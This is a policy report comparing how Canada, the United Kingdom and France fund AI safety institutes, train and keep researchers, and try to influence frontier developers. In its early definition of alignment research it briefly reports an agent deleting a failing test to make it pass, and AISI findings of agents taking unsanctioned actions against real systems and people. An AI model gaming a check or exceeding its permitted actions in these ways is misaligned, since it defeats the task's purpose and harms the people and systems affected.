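# How Canada, the United Kingdom and France have shaped AI safety research and international norms

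## What a middle power in AI is, and what influence would mean

Canada, the United Kingdom and France are advanced economies with long records in artificial intelligence research, but they do not control the companies that train the most capable AI models. Nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. Since 2023 the three governments have set up state bodies to study the risks of advanced AI, paid for research on reducing those risks, and hosted meetings at which companies and other governments made promises about them. How much they have done is easier to establish than whether it changed what the companies or other governments did.

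A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a question about chemistry. Because the most capable models keep improving, lawmakers who need a fixed threshold usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, because better training methods let developers achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a very strong model can fall below the threshold.

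*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A programming agent told to make a failing test pass may delete the test, which satisfies the literal request but defeats its purpose. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds research on their risks, disclosed more serious cases. It reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

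*AI safety capacity* is the stock of people, money, computing power, model access and institutions with which a country can study and reduce such risks. A government can buy or train most of these, but only a frontier model's developer can grant access to it, and the developer's own government can block that access. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, note that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, describes how little such arrangements guarantee. Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, but less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The US government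 later lifted the order. Its allies had no vote on either decision.

### Which countries count

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. They have defined the term by a state's military and economic strength, its regional influence, its conduct in multilateral bodies, and how its own diplomats describe it. Writers on AI mostly use the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

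In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026), Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues define an AI middle power by its position rather than its wealth. It is a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model while a company is creating it, but still has some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. That leverage can come from a large market, regional influence or rule-making. The survey therefore includes Kenya and Nigeria, where legislators are drafting demanding AI bills, as well as members of the G7.

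A country counts as hosting no frontier developer if, by published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a model at or above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models. Both companies fall below the threshold, so France and Canada meet this half of the definition, though Schwab and colleagues treat them as boundary cases. If a developer based in either country later trained a model that reached the threshold, that country would no longer qualify.

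The "purchase" half is less difficult. Schwab and colleagues checked the spread of their sample with a composite score that combines economic weight, defence, resources and computing infrastructure, diplomacy, democratic institutions and participation in AI governance. France and the United Kingdom score highest, with France at 8.15, while Kenya scores lowest at 3.42. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, from November 2026, describes Canada as a middle power that has given up on one comprehensive AI law in favour of domestic capacity, narrower statutes and coalitions on particular issues.

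### Google DeepMind and the British case

The United Kingdom is much harder to classify, because Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, is based in London. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls DeepMind the only leading Western frontier laboratory outside the United States, and also calls the United Kingdom a middle power. These descriptions are consistent only if a country can host a laboratory without controlling it.

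The company's history suggests that they are. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later, according to Reuters' *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025). Verdict gives the price as £400 million. Davies (2024), in *A Lost Decade?*, found no formal government statement on the sale and only one mention of DeepMind that year in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers review and block takeovers of AI companies, was passed seven years after the sale.

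Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in April 2023 that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In August 2026, Google moved the leadership of its AI work from London to California under Koray Kavukcuoglu, as Hassabis stepped back. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports two competing accounts of why Hassabis stepped back, but under both, the decision to move the leadership was Alphabet's.

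International commitments have also followed ownership. In May 2024 Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that the United Kingdom co-hosted. Signatories promised to be open with the public about their safety evaluations, except where this would raise risks or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They also promised to share more detailed material with their home governments, which for Google means the United States, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. The British government helped to broker the pledge, but the pledge gave it no home-government claim on Google's laboratory in London.

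One could still argue that the United Kingdom fails the test if "headquarters" is read literally, because DeepMind is a developer with its headquarters in London. Schwab and colleagues nevertheless include the country in their twenty, and British sources also treat it as a middle power. In the speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), Kendall, then technology secretary, spoke of working with "other so-called middle power nations" and said that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) classes the country as a middle power because the frontier models and most of the computing power are in the United States.

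Control of a frontier developer is the better criterion because whoever has it can order a model's release, delay or withdrawal. A middle power is therefore an advanced economy other than the United States and China that controls no frontier developer, and the United Kingdom meets this definition.

The United Kingdom is an unusual middle power in AI. Schwab and colleagues say their twenty jurisdictions must all govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. This is somewhat too strong for the United Kingdom, which levies a digital services tax on large technology companies and has DeepMind's London staff under its laws. British universities and AISI's recruiters can also reach those staff easily. British ministers still cannot stop a Gemini release, but Canada and France have no quite comparable advantage, and some of the apparent success of British policy may owe a good deal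 to DeepMind being based in London.

### Three scientific starting points

Canada's standing comes from university groups that kept working on neural networks and on learning by trial and error when most of the field doubted both. Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with a deep neural network, by a margin that turned much of the field towards the method. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. In Montreal, Yoshua Bengio built the group that became Mila and did early work on neural models of language. Richard Sutton, at the University of Alberta in Edmonton from 2003, developed much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by pursuing rewards. Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton are now the main centres of AI research in the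 three cities. Of their founding figures, Hinton and Bengio have become two of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risk from AI, while Sutton has argued that people should welcome AI succeeding humans.

In Britain, AI research and concern about its risks developed close together. Hassabis met Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, at University College London's Gatsby unit for computational neuroscience, which Hinton had set up. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its AlphaFold system made a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes in 2020. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and academics in Cambridge had started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Both centres took catastrophic risk from advanced AI seriously when few machine-learning departments did. Oxford closed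 its institute in 2024, but by then the British state could recruit from a community that had spent more than a decade studying these risks.

France's strength is mathematics. The École normale supérieure and the École polytechnique train small, selective cohorts in mathematics to a very high level, and many graduates go on to Inria, the national research institute for computer science. Inria researchers led the development of scikit-learn, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries. American companies came to Paris to hire these people, with Facebook opening an AI laboratory there in 2015 and Google in 2018. Mistral's three founders studied at the same schools and left DeepMind and Meta to start the company in 2023. During the 2010s France had no centre for research on catastrophic AI risk as large as those in Oxford and Cambridge, so its later safety work drew more on people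 trained in statistics, software verification and cybersecurity.

### Telling influence from activity

Good science gives a country something to offer, but influence requires more. A country has influence when a frontier developer changes a model or procedure, researchers elsewhere take up a result, or another government adopts a rule, and that change would not have happened without the country's action. This last condition makes the influence *counterfactual*.

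Much of the evidence usually cited for influence does not show that a developer changed its model. Cavanaugh and Singer cite AISI's early access to Mythos as a sign of how far Anthropic trusts the institute. Kendall said that AISI had tested and verified Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability, and that its analysis drew attention across the world. Such access and attention are valuable, and influence on a developer is unlikely without them.

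Suppose that the UK's AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes the flaw before release. Whether AISI made the difference depends on what the developer's own testers, a contractor or a US agency would have found, and when. If one of them would have caught the flaw a week later, AISI's contribution was to find it a week sooner, which could matter a great deal if the release was two days away but hardly at all if it was two months away. Nobody can observe the same episode both with and without AISI, which is an example of what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Large trials address this problem by comparing averages over many cases, but here there are only a handful of frontier developers and three countries, and nobody assigned the policies at random.

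Several governments also tend to push for the same thing at once. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document explaining how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that in August sixty British lawmakers accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside bodies including AISI had tested the model, though it had not given AISI access before the release.

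Google might well have published some safety documents even without the Seoul pledge. It had made overlapping promises to the White House in 2023 and under a voluntary international code of conduct that October, and its own researchers had proposed model cards in 2018, before any government asked for them. The delay is more informative, because it shows that the pledge did not get Google to release the safety information alongside the model.

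The people best placed to know what changed are also seldom neutral. A safety institute has a budget to defend, and a developer gains credit for appearing to listen to one. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the details, so outsiders see little beyond a joint statement. A less obvious problem is judging what research grants changed, because a scientist who takes public money in Montreal or London might have done the same work with money from a company or an American foundation.

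A dated record showing that a developer planned one thing, received a specific finding and then did another is among the strongest evidence of influence. An admission against the speaker's own interest is also stronger evidence than praise. Where neither is available, one can compare developers that accepted a procedure with developers that refused it, or check whether a practice continued after the government behind it stopped promoting it. Most claims about the three countries will be stated as probabilities, often with wide ranges.

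The three countries have tried to exert influence through public funding, the training and hiring of researchers, government testing of models, grants for alignment research outside the companies, shared scientific assessments, summits, laws that companies must follow to sell in a market, and joint action with other governments. Some of this influence is much easier to trace than the rest. A fix to a model's safeguards has a date and sometimes a changelog. A doctoral student who learned to take AI risk seriously in Montreal and argues for a delayed release in San Francisco ten years later may matter more, but that influence leaves almost no record.

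## How much public money reaches AI safety

Public funding pays for the staff, grants and computers on which most of the other channels depend. Governments publish their budgets, but the sums are hard to compare. One minister may announce a sum for five years while another gives no period. Part of the sum may come from money set aside in an earlier budget, and a department may spend far less than it planned. French state auditors therefore distinguish between money that a government has *programmed* (planned for a purpose), money it has *committed* through a contract or award, and money it has spent.

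Governments also use the word "safety" for different things. The narrowest useful measure is the budget of the national safety institute (AISI in the United Kingdom). Wider measures include cyber defence and biosecurity, which makes the totals much larger.

### Canada

Canada adopted the world's first national AI strategy in 2017, when the federal budget provided C$125 million for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The government asked CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, to run it. Most of the money went to Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii, and to research chairs that kept professors in Canada or brought them there. A second phase, from 2021, added up to C$443.8 million over ten years for research, talent, computing and commercial use. Safety was not the main purpose of either phase, but Bengio and both co-directors of the later safety research programme hold some of the chairs, so some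 of the money for general research has supported people who work on safety.

Canada's April 2024 federal budget gave AI safety its own line, with C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. This was part of a C$2.4 billion AI package that included C$2 billion for computing. The institute opened that November. According to Brooks (2024) in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, the largest part of its budget is a C$27 million contribution to a research programme at CIFAR. That leaves C$23 million for everything else, including work by the National Research Council on government priorities such as cybersecurity.

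The CIFAR programme pays for many small projects. Its first call offered about C$100,000 for up to a year, and a second scheme offered networks of researchers up to C$700,000 over two or three years (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The whole C$27 million would fund about 270 of the smaller grants. The programme's first priorities were current and emerging risks such as deepfakes, privacy and bias, and its directors set aside the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. So even the C$27 million overstates what Canada spends on the most severe risks.

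Later budgets have mostly funded computing. The November 2025 budget promised C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that, so about C$126 million was new. In June 2026 Mark Carney's government launched a new national strategy, "AI for All", whose three aims are trust, opportunity and sovereignty (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The new National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which includes Bengio, will advise on making AI safer, but also on faster adoption, national champions and Canadian-controlled infrastructure. Any safety money from the strategy would be in addition to the C$50 million.

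### France

The best account of French spending is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's independent state auditor. It covers two phases of the national AI strategy that President Macron announced in March 2018.

For the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, the state budgeted €1.527 billion and committed about €1.272 billion. Research received €588 million, a third more than the €445 million originally planned, while support for AI in the wider economy received €114 million of a planned €390 million. University courses below doctoral level received none of their planned €128 million. Another €366 million went to defence and security projects such as ARTEMIS.IA, a data-analysis system for the armed forces. These projects have little to do with making AI models safe, and none of the budget's five headings was for AI safety.

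Even these figures are approximate. The government paid for the first phase largely by moving money from existing programmes, and more than twenty bodies helped run it. When the Cour des comptes asked for consistent accounts, officials had great difficulty reconstructing them.

The second phase, from 2023 to 2025, was meant to spread AI through the economy. The state programmed €1.1 billion for it, a third less than ministers had first announced, although the audit describes this sum as "invested". By 30 June 2025, with six months left, recipients had used only 35 per cent of it, or roughly €385 million. Most schemes had started slowly. The government had also cut the total because of pressure on public finances, and had redirected funds to generative AI, which it had not foreseen when it planned the phase in 2021.

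France nonetheless rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. More than 4,000 French researchers now work on AI, and the number of AI start-ups has doubled since 2021 to over 1,000. It is hard to say how much of this the strategy caused. The start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, far more than the state had budgeted for the whole phase, and some of that investment would surely have come without the strategy.

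The auditors were much less satisfied with the rest. Companies outside the technology sector got little help to adopt AI, schools and universities had barely begun to adapt their teaching, and the civil service was behind. By 2025 the government had still largely not acted on about a third of the recommendations that the mathematician Cédric Villani made to it in 2018. The auditors did find significant progress on "trust", but that heading covers much more than the safety of the most capable models.

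France's AI safety body is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. The government launched it in January 2025 as an arrangement among existing state bodies, without creating a new legal entity. It therefore uses their staff and budgets, and there seems to be no public figure for a budget of its own. France does spend public money on AI safety, but nobody outside the administration can say how much.

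### The United Kingdom

The British government began with a much larger sum than Canada would. In April 2023 it promised an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which was correct for the year to March 2026. For the four years after that, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AISI, allotted it £60 million a year, or £240 million in all, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). With inflation at 2.5 per cent, £60 million would buy about 7 per cent less in the last of those years than in the first.

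AISI is a small item in British science spending. DSIT planned to spend £58.5 billion on research and development over the same four years, and AISI's £240 million is 0.4 per cent of that. The Met Office, the national weather service, was to get six times as much as AISI.

AISI's share of AI spending is larger. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the £240 million came out of £2 billion that the government set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Highways Magazine confirms that the £2 billion covers the same four years, so AISI's share is 12 per cent. The national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, has also committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to a government announcement reproduced by UKPOL. The funder spends some of this on DSIT's behalf, so the two totals may overlap. If they do not overlap at all, AISI's share of the combined total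 is just under 7 per cent.

HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the Chancellor, John Healey, included it in the Budget four days later. The Treasury did not say what period the sum covers, although the same package gives the AI Economics Institute £23 million "over three years" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

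The government has not confirmed the period over which AISI will receive the £120 million. If AISI receives it in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If AISI receives it all in one year, its budget will triple to £180 million and then fall back, which would suit buying computers much better than hiring permanent staff. The three-year schedule seems more likely, because existing spending plans run to March 2030.

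There is also some doubt about whether AISI has kept its existing £60 million a year, to which the new money would be added. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's incoming government abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that one peer, Lionel Tarassenko, feared a year of disruption and asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum. The Treasury described the new money as "additional", which suggests that the existing funding has continued after the move.

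How much of the October package counts as AI safety spending depends heavily on the definition of safety. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the package at more than £700 million by Budget day. AISI's £120 million is about a sixth of that. A new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, gets £40 million and plainly belongs under AI safety as well. The package also contains £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. All three use AI to defend against attackers, some of whom will use AI themselves. Including them brings the safety share to nearly two-thirds of the package. Ministers can honestly quote either share, but only the lower one is comparable with the Canadian figure.

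### The three countries compared

To make the countries comparable, the figures below are in US dollars per year and count only the national safety institute's budget as safety spending. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or $1.34 to the pound. The rates of $0.72 for a Canadian dollar and $1.15 for a euro are round assumptions. Populations are about 70 million for the United Kingdom, 41.5 million for Canada and 69 million for France.

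| Country | Planned public AI spending per year | Safety institute per year | Safety share | Safety spending per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $670 million (£2 billion over four years) | $80 million | 12% | $1.15 |
| Canada | $346 million (C$2.4 billion over five years) | $7 million | 2% | $0.17 |
| France | $422 million (€1.1 billion over three years) | No separate figure | Unknown | Unknown |

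The United Kingdom plans to spend about eleven times as much as Canada on its institute, and nearly seven times as much per head. These figures exclude the new £120 million, which, spread over three years, would raise the British figure to $1.91 per head. To match Canada per head, the French bodies in INESIA would together need to spend about €10 million a year on this work, which they may well do already. Matching the United Kingdom would take about €69 million a year.

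The shares are less reliable than the sums, because the three totals for AI spending cover different things. The Canadian total leaves out the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, for example, although including it would only lower the safety share from 2.1 to 1.9 per cent. All the figures are for planned spending, and DSIT warned that its allocations were a guide and might not match what it spent. If Canada or the United Kingdom spent as slowly as France did in its second phase, its actual safety spending would be well under half the planned amount. AISI, at least, has visible staff and output, so much of its money has clearly been spent as intended. In Canada, CIFAR announced C$1 million for a global AI safety initiative in February 2026 and a little over C$1 million for research on social aspects of safety in March. Both sums are commitments that recipients will spend later.

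For comparison, Australia's AI safety institute has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in the current year. AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that a senator criticised the sum as modest beside those of the United Kingdom and Canada. Per head, Australia's funding is roughly level with Canada's, while the United Kingdom's is higher.

All of these sums are tiny compared with what AI companies earn and spend. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of 2 November, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in AISI's planned annual budget in a little over ten hours and the Canadian institute's in less than one. Revenue is not spending on safety research, which developers seldom disclose. In the Lords debate on DSIT's abolition, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon put the leading companies'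 spending on AI at about £500 billion in 2026, and the British state's at roughly 0.3 per cent of that. By his figure, the companies spend more than £8,000 on AI for every pound in AISI's original plan.

### What the money can and cannot buy

The AI Security Institute lists early access to unreleased models among its resources, but money cannot buy that access, and the US order on Mythos would have shut out even an institute with ten times the budget. A larger budget probably does help indirectly, because developers have more reason to open their models to testers who can find serious flaws, and good testers are expensive. A body with Canada's budget has much less to offer in return for access, however good its researchers are.

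None of these budgets could pay for computing at frontier scale. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion (about $2 billion) of public computing, built up over several years of investment. Lowey reports that Amazon expected to make capital investments of about $25 billion per quarter in 2025, or roughly $2 billion a week, most of it for AI. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer that the University of Bristol launched in July 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The developer xAI had around 200,000 in its Memphis data centre at about the same time.

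The three governments keep adding computing capacity. In its 2025 Spending Review, the British government pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It later announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan with £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. The two sums of £750 million may overlap. France has extended its public computing capacity and invested in a new supercomputer. In Canada, Nicolas Papernot, a director of the CIFAR programme, said that the C$2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat", meaning that it gave academics just enough to continue their research.

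This gap limits some kinds of research more than others. Public researchers cannot afford to train a frontier model from scratch, so they cannot easily check how a change in training methods would affect the safety of the largest models. Testing a finished model takes far less computing, and if the developer grants access, the tests can run on the developer's own machines. Researchers can also do much useful work on smaller models whose weights anyone can download, although the results may not apply to the most capable models.

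Companies sometimes fill the gap with gifts. The new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, has £100 million of public money and will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. These credits let the lab use the companies' models for free, up to a stated value at the companies' prices, though supplying them may cost the companies much less. HM Treasury presents the credits as a "vote of confidence" in the United Kingdom. They could also make up two-thirds of the lab's resources on paper, so a national security laboratory will depend heavily on two foreign companies and on their government's permission to export.

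Small sums achieve the most when spent on people and tools. According to DSIT (2026), AISI had tested more than thirty advanced models and employed over a hundred technical staff by July 2026. Its budget also covers other employees, grants and running costs. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, so other institutes can use it without paying to develop their own. In a field with so few specialists, C$100,000 can also determine whether a young researcher spends a year on safety or on something else.

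Papernot suggested that cheap research on cryptographic methods could spare governments the much larger cost of testing AI models. These methods can in principle let a developer prove that its model has a certain property, or has passed a certain test, without handing the model over. The developer would then pay for the testing, and a regulator would only have to check the proof, which can take very little computing.

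## Training, keeping and losing researchers

Most AI safety researchers begin with a doctorate in machine learning or a related subject, then take a first job at a university, a company or a public institute. Many later move abroad or to a company that pays several times as much, and some come back. A government can spend money at any of these points. Canada has concentrated on keeping professors, and France on institutes and doctoral places. The United Kingdom also pays for doctorates, but unlike the other two, it has hired a large group of technical specialists directly into government.

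### The doctorate

Canada trains doctoral students mostly by supporting the professors who supervise them. Davidson (2026) reports in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* that more than 250 graduate students complete their studies at Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii each year, and that many go on to work on AI in universities or industry. Davidson does not break this rough measure of how many people Canada trains down by employer or country, so we cannot tell from it how many stay.

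France paid for students more directly. In the first phase of its strategy, it set up interdisciplinary AI institutes, known as 3IA, in which universities and research bodies work with companies. According to Inria estimates cited by the Cour des comptes, over four years the institutes and their 150 or more partners brought together over 500 researchers, paid for nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. The strategy also led to about 300 doctoral contracts and roughly a hundred industrial theses, for which a company employs the student and a public laboratory supervises the research.

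The institutes began work in earnest only in 2021, three years after Macron announced the strategy, and the auditors thought that some of the research plans risked being out of date by then. An international jury had given more weight to the proposed projects than to the strength of the institutions behind them, which may be why it passed over Paris-Saclay, one of the country's main research universities.

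In the United Kingdom, UK Research and Innovation funds centres for doctoral training, which admit a group of students each year to work on a common theme. It announced sixteen such centres for AI in 2019 and another twelve in 2023. One of the first sixteen, run by King's College London and Imperial College London, was for "safe and trusted" AI. It emphasised symbolic methods, in which people write down a system's rules and knowledge explicitly. Systems built this way differ considerably from the large neural networks that AISI now tests.

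### Chairs for professors

A new professor of machine learning can usually earn much more at a company, so all three countries offer research money to make a university post more attractive. The largest scheme is the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. The federal government pays for it, CIFAR runs it, and a university employs the professor. Each holder belongs to one of the three national institutes and gets five years of funding for research and training students (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). One holder told CIFAR (2025) that the attractions were extra money for the research group, access to new computer clusters and the chance to work with other holders.

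In May 2026 CIFAR awarded 42 chairs, which brought the total to 143. CIFAR lists twenty renewals, twenty new appointments and two nominations at the Vector Institute. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, reports that the C$24 million for these awards was the last of CIFAR's C$162.2 million for the programme. The C$24 million comes to about C$114,000 a year for each chair, enough for perhaps three doctoral students. This cannot match a company's salary offer, but professors probably value it because it is predictable and has few conditions.

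Chair holders are also fairly free to work with companies. CIFAR renewed the chair of Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia shortly after he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that is trying to build self-improving AI. Investors valued the company at US$4 billion in its first funding round. In the same batch, CIFAR renewed the chair of David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety at the University of Toronto. The programme selects for excellence in AI research generally, so it can strengthen safety research while also speeding up the development of more capable systems.

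The May awards brought some people to Canada. The University of Alberta, for example, recruited Jocelyn Chen and Erin Grant from New York University and the biologist Russell Dinnage from Florida. Three-quarters of the 42 chairs are at Amii, which has recently been looking for people who can apply AI in other disciplines. That is a reasonable aim, but it adds few people who study the risks of frontier models.

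Funding after this batch is less clear. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes asked for another C$186 million to extend the programme to 2036. Their letter, quoted in BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*, requested "an immediate and robust response". The federal government put off its answer until it had a new national strategy. Existing chairs are funded until at least March 2027, and Elissa Strome, who runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, said that an extension within the fiscal year would leave no gap. But universities often hire nine to twelve months ahead, so a candidate may accept an offer from Zurich or Boston before the government decides.

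Canada has meanwhile begun to spend much more per person on scholars from abroad in all fields. University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy* describes awards of C$500,000 or C$1 million a year for eight years to most of the first recipients. Even the smaller award is more than four times what an AI chair provides.

France created 43 AI chairs in 2020 in addition to those at its 3IA institutes. Universities, companies and local authorities share the cost, and the defence innovation agency helps pay for four. A French chair is therefore more likely than a Canadian one to have a company involved from the start. The company's involvement gives the professor a reason to stay and the company some say in the topic, and few companies outside the AI industry have much reason to choose alignment research.

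The Cour des comptes found that France did less well at recruiting researchers from abroad, including through its "Choose France" scheme. People in the field blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in. The auditors also criticised the funding of research through a series of short-lived calls for projects. The 3IA institutes did not know whether they would keep their funding until the state turned them into "IA Clusters" in the second phase, after what the auditors call a long and erratic process. That uncertainty could matter as much as salary to a researcher choosing between Paris and a permanent post elsewhere.

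The British equivalents are the Turing AI Fellowships, which since 2019 have funded established researchers for up to five years each, and the Global Talent visa. The visa makes it easier to recruit people to Britain because recognised researchers can live and work there without a job offer. It does nothing to keep them in a university, since they can move to DeepMind or AISI without applying for a new visa.

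### Where researchers go

The widest recent count is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the company Zeki. Zeki tracks moves between countries by people with visible work in AI, such as a paper, a dataset or a new model. Its data do not cover China. Stanford HAI reports net movement (arrivals minus departures) as a rolling twelve-month average. The table multiplies that average by twelve to approximate an annual figure, assuming the underlying counts are monthly.

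| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Net movement over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | +62 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | −85 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | +1 |
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | +312 |

Canada has more AI researchers per head than the United States, and its net loss in 2025 was under 0.3 per cent of them. The loss is small, but it follows a strong inflow around 2020 and came while the government was still adding chairs. The chairs did not prevent the loss, though it might have been larger without them. This figure also counts all departures equally, although losing one professor can matter a great deal, partly because professors train other researchers. If chair holders supervised all of the 250 students who finish at the Canadian institutes each year, each would produce about nine graduates over a five-year term. The true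 number is lower because other professors supervise students too.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, instead draws on 616 million public career profiles collected by the company Revelio Labs. From these, Interface identified about 1.6 million people with technical AI skills or AI-related work and used a language model to sort them into three tiers. The top tier consists of people who research or build deep-learning systems. Between April 2024 and September 2025, France fell well down the national ranking, and Germany narrowed the gap with the United Kingdom in the top tier. French visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9 per cent in 2025, according to provisional figures. For the first time in Interface's data, more AI workers moved from the United States to Europe than the other way.

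Some of these changes look too large to come from training or migration. Science|Business, reporting the same data, says Germany's top tier grew by 65 per cent in a year and Italy's by 117 per cent. Many of the additional people were probably already there and had changed their job titles or updated their profiles as AI became fashionable. The language model also put one profile in five in the wrong tier when Interface checked it against 100 profiles sorted by hand. Interface argues that the totals are still reliable, which is plausible for large differences between countries but less so for small ones.

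Stanford HAI shows France holding level and Interface shows it losing ground, but they measure different groups. A mathematician at Inria with many papers and no online career profile would appear only in Stanford HAI's count, while an engineer at a Paris bank might appear only in Interface's. The French auditors' count of more than 4,000 AI researchers is narrower than either. France seems to have kept its academic core while becoming less attractive to foreign engineers.

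These figures reveal little about safety researchers, because neither source has a category for them and there are very few of them. AISI's hundred or so technical staff equal about 0.3 per cent of the British total in Zeki's data. In *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, Davidson (2026) counts just over 55 experts, from several disciplines, in the CIFAR safety programme. If all of AISI's technical staff moved to San Francisco in one year, the British balance would turn negative, but the chart would not show that those who left were safety researchers. If they all moved to Google DeepMind's offices in London, the balance would not change.

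### How AISI hired its technical staff

AISI is the clearest case of a government recruiting people away from frontier developers. Geoffrey Irving, its first chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Christopher Summerfield and Yarin Gal, both Oxford professors, served as research directors. Well-known leaders probably made it easier to hire younger researchers, who could expect good supervision and a reference that companies would respect.

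Pay was the main obstacle, and AISI partly overcame it by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. One advertised package at the top grade had a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. AISI also pays a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base salary, worth about £20,000 a year at that grade. In a 2025 advertisement for a research director, AISI said it would consider paying more than £145,000 and asked recruits to stay for at least twelve months.

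Although these salaries are high for the British government, they are low for the field. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and that some call their time at AISI a "tour of duty". Even US$2 million spread over four years would pay about two and a half times AISI's usual maximum salary. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value rose from about US$4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible US$900 billion by May 2026, so the stake could have grown more than two-hundredfold, before allowing for dilution by later investors.

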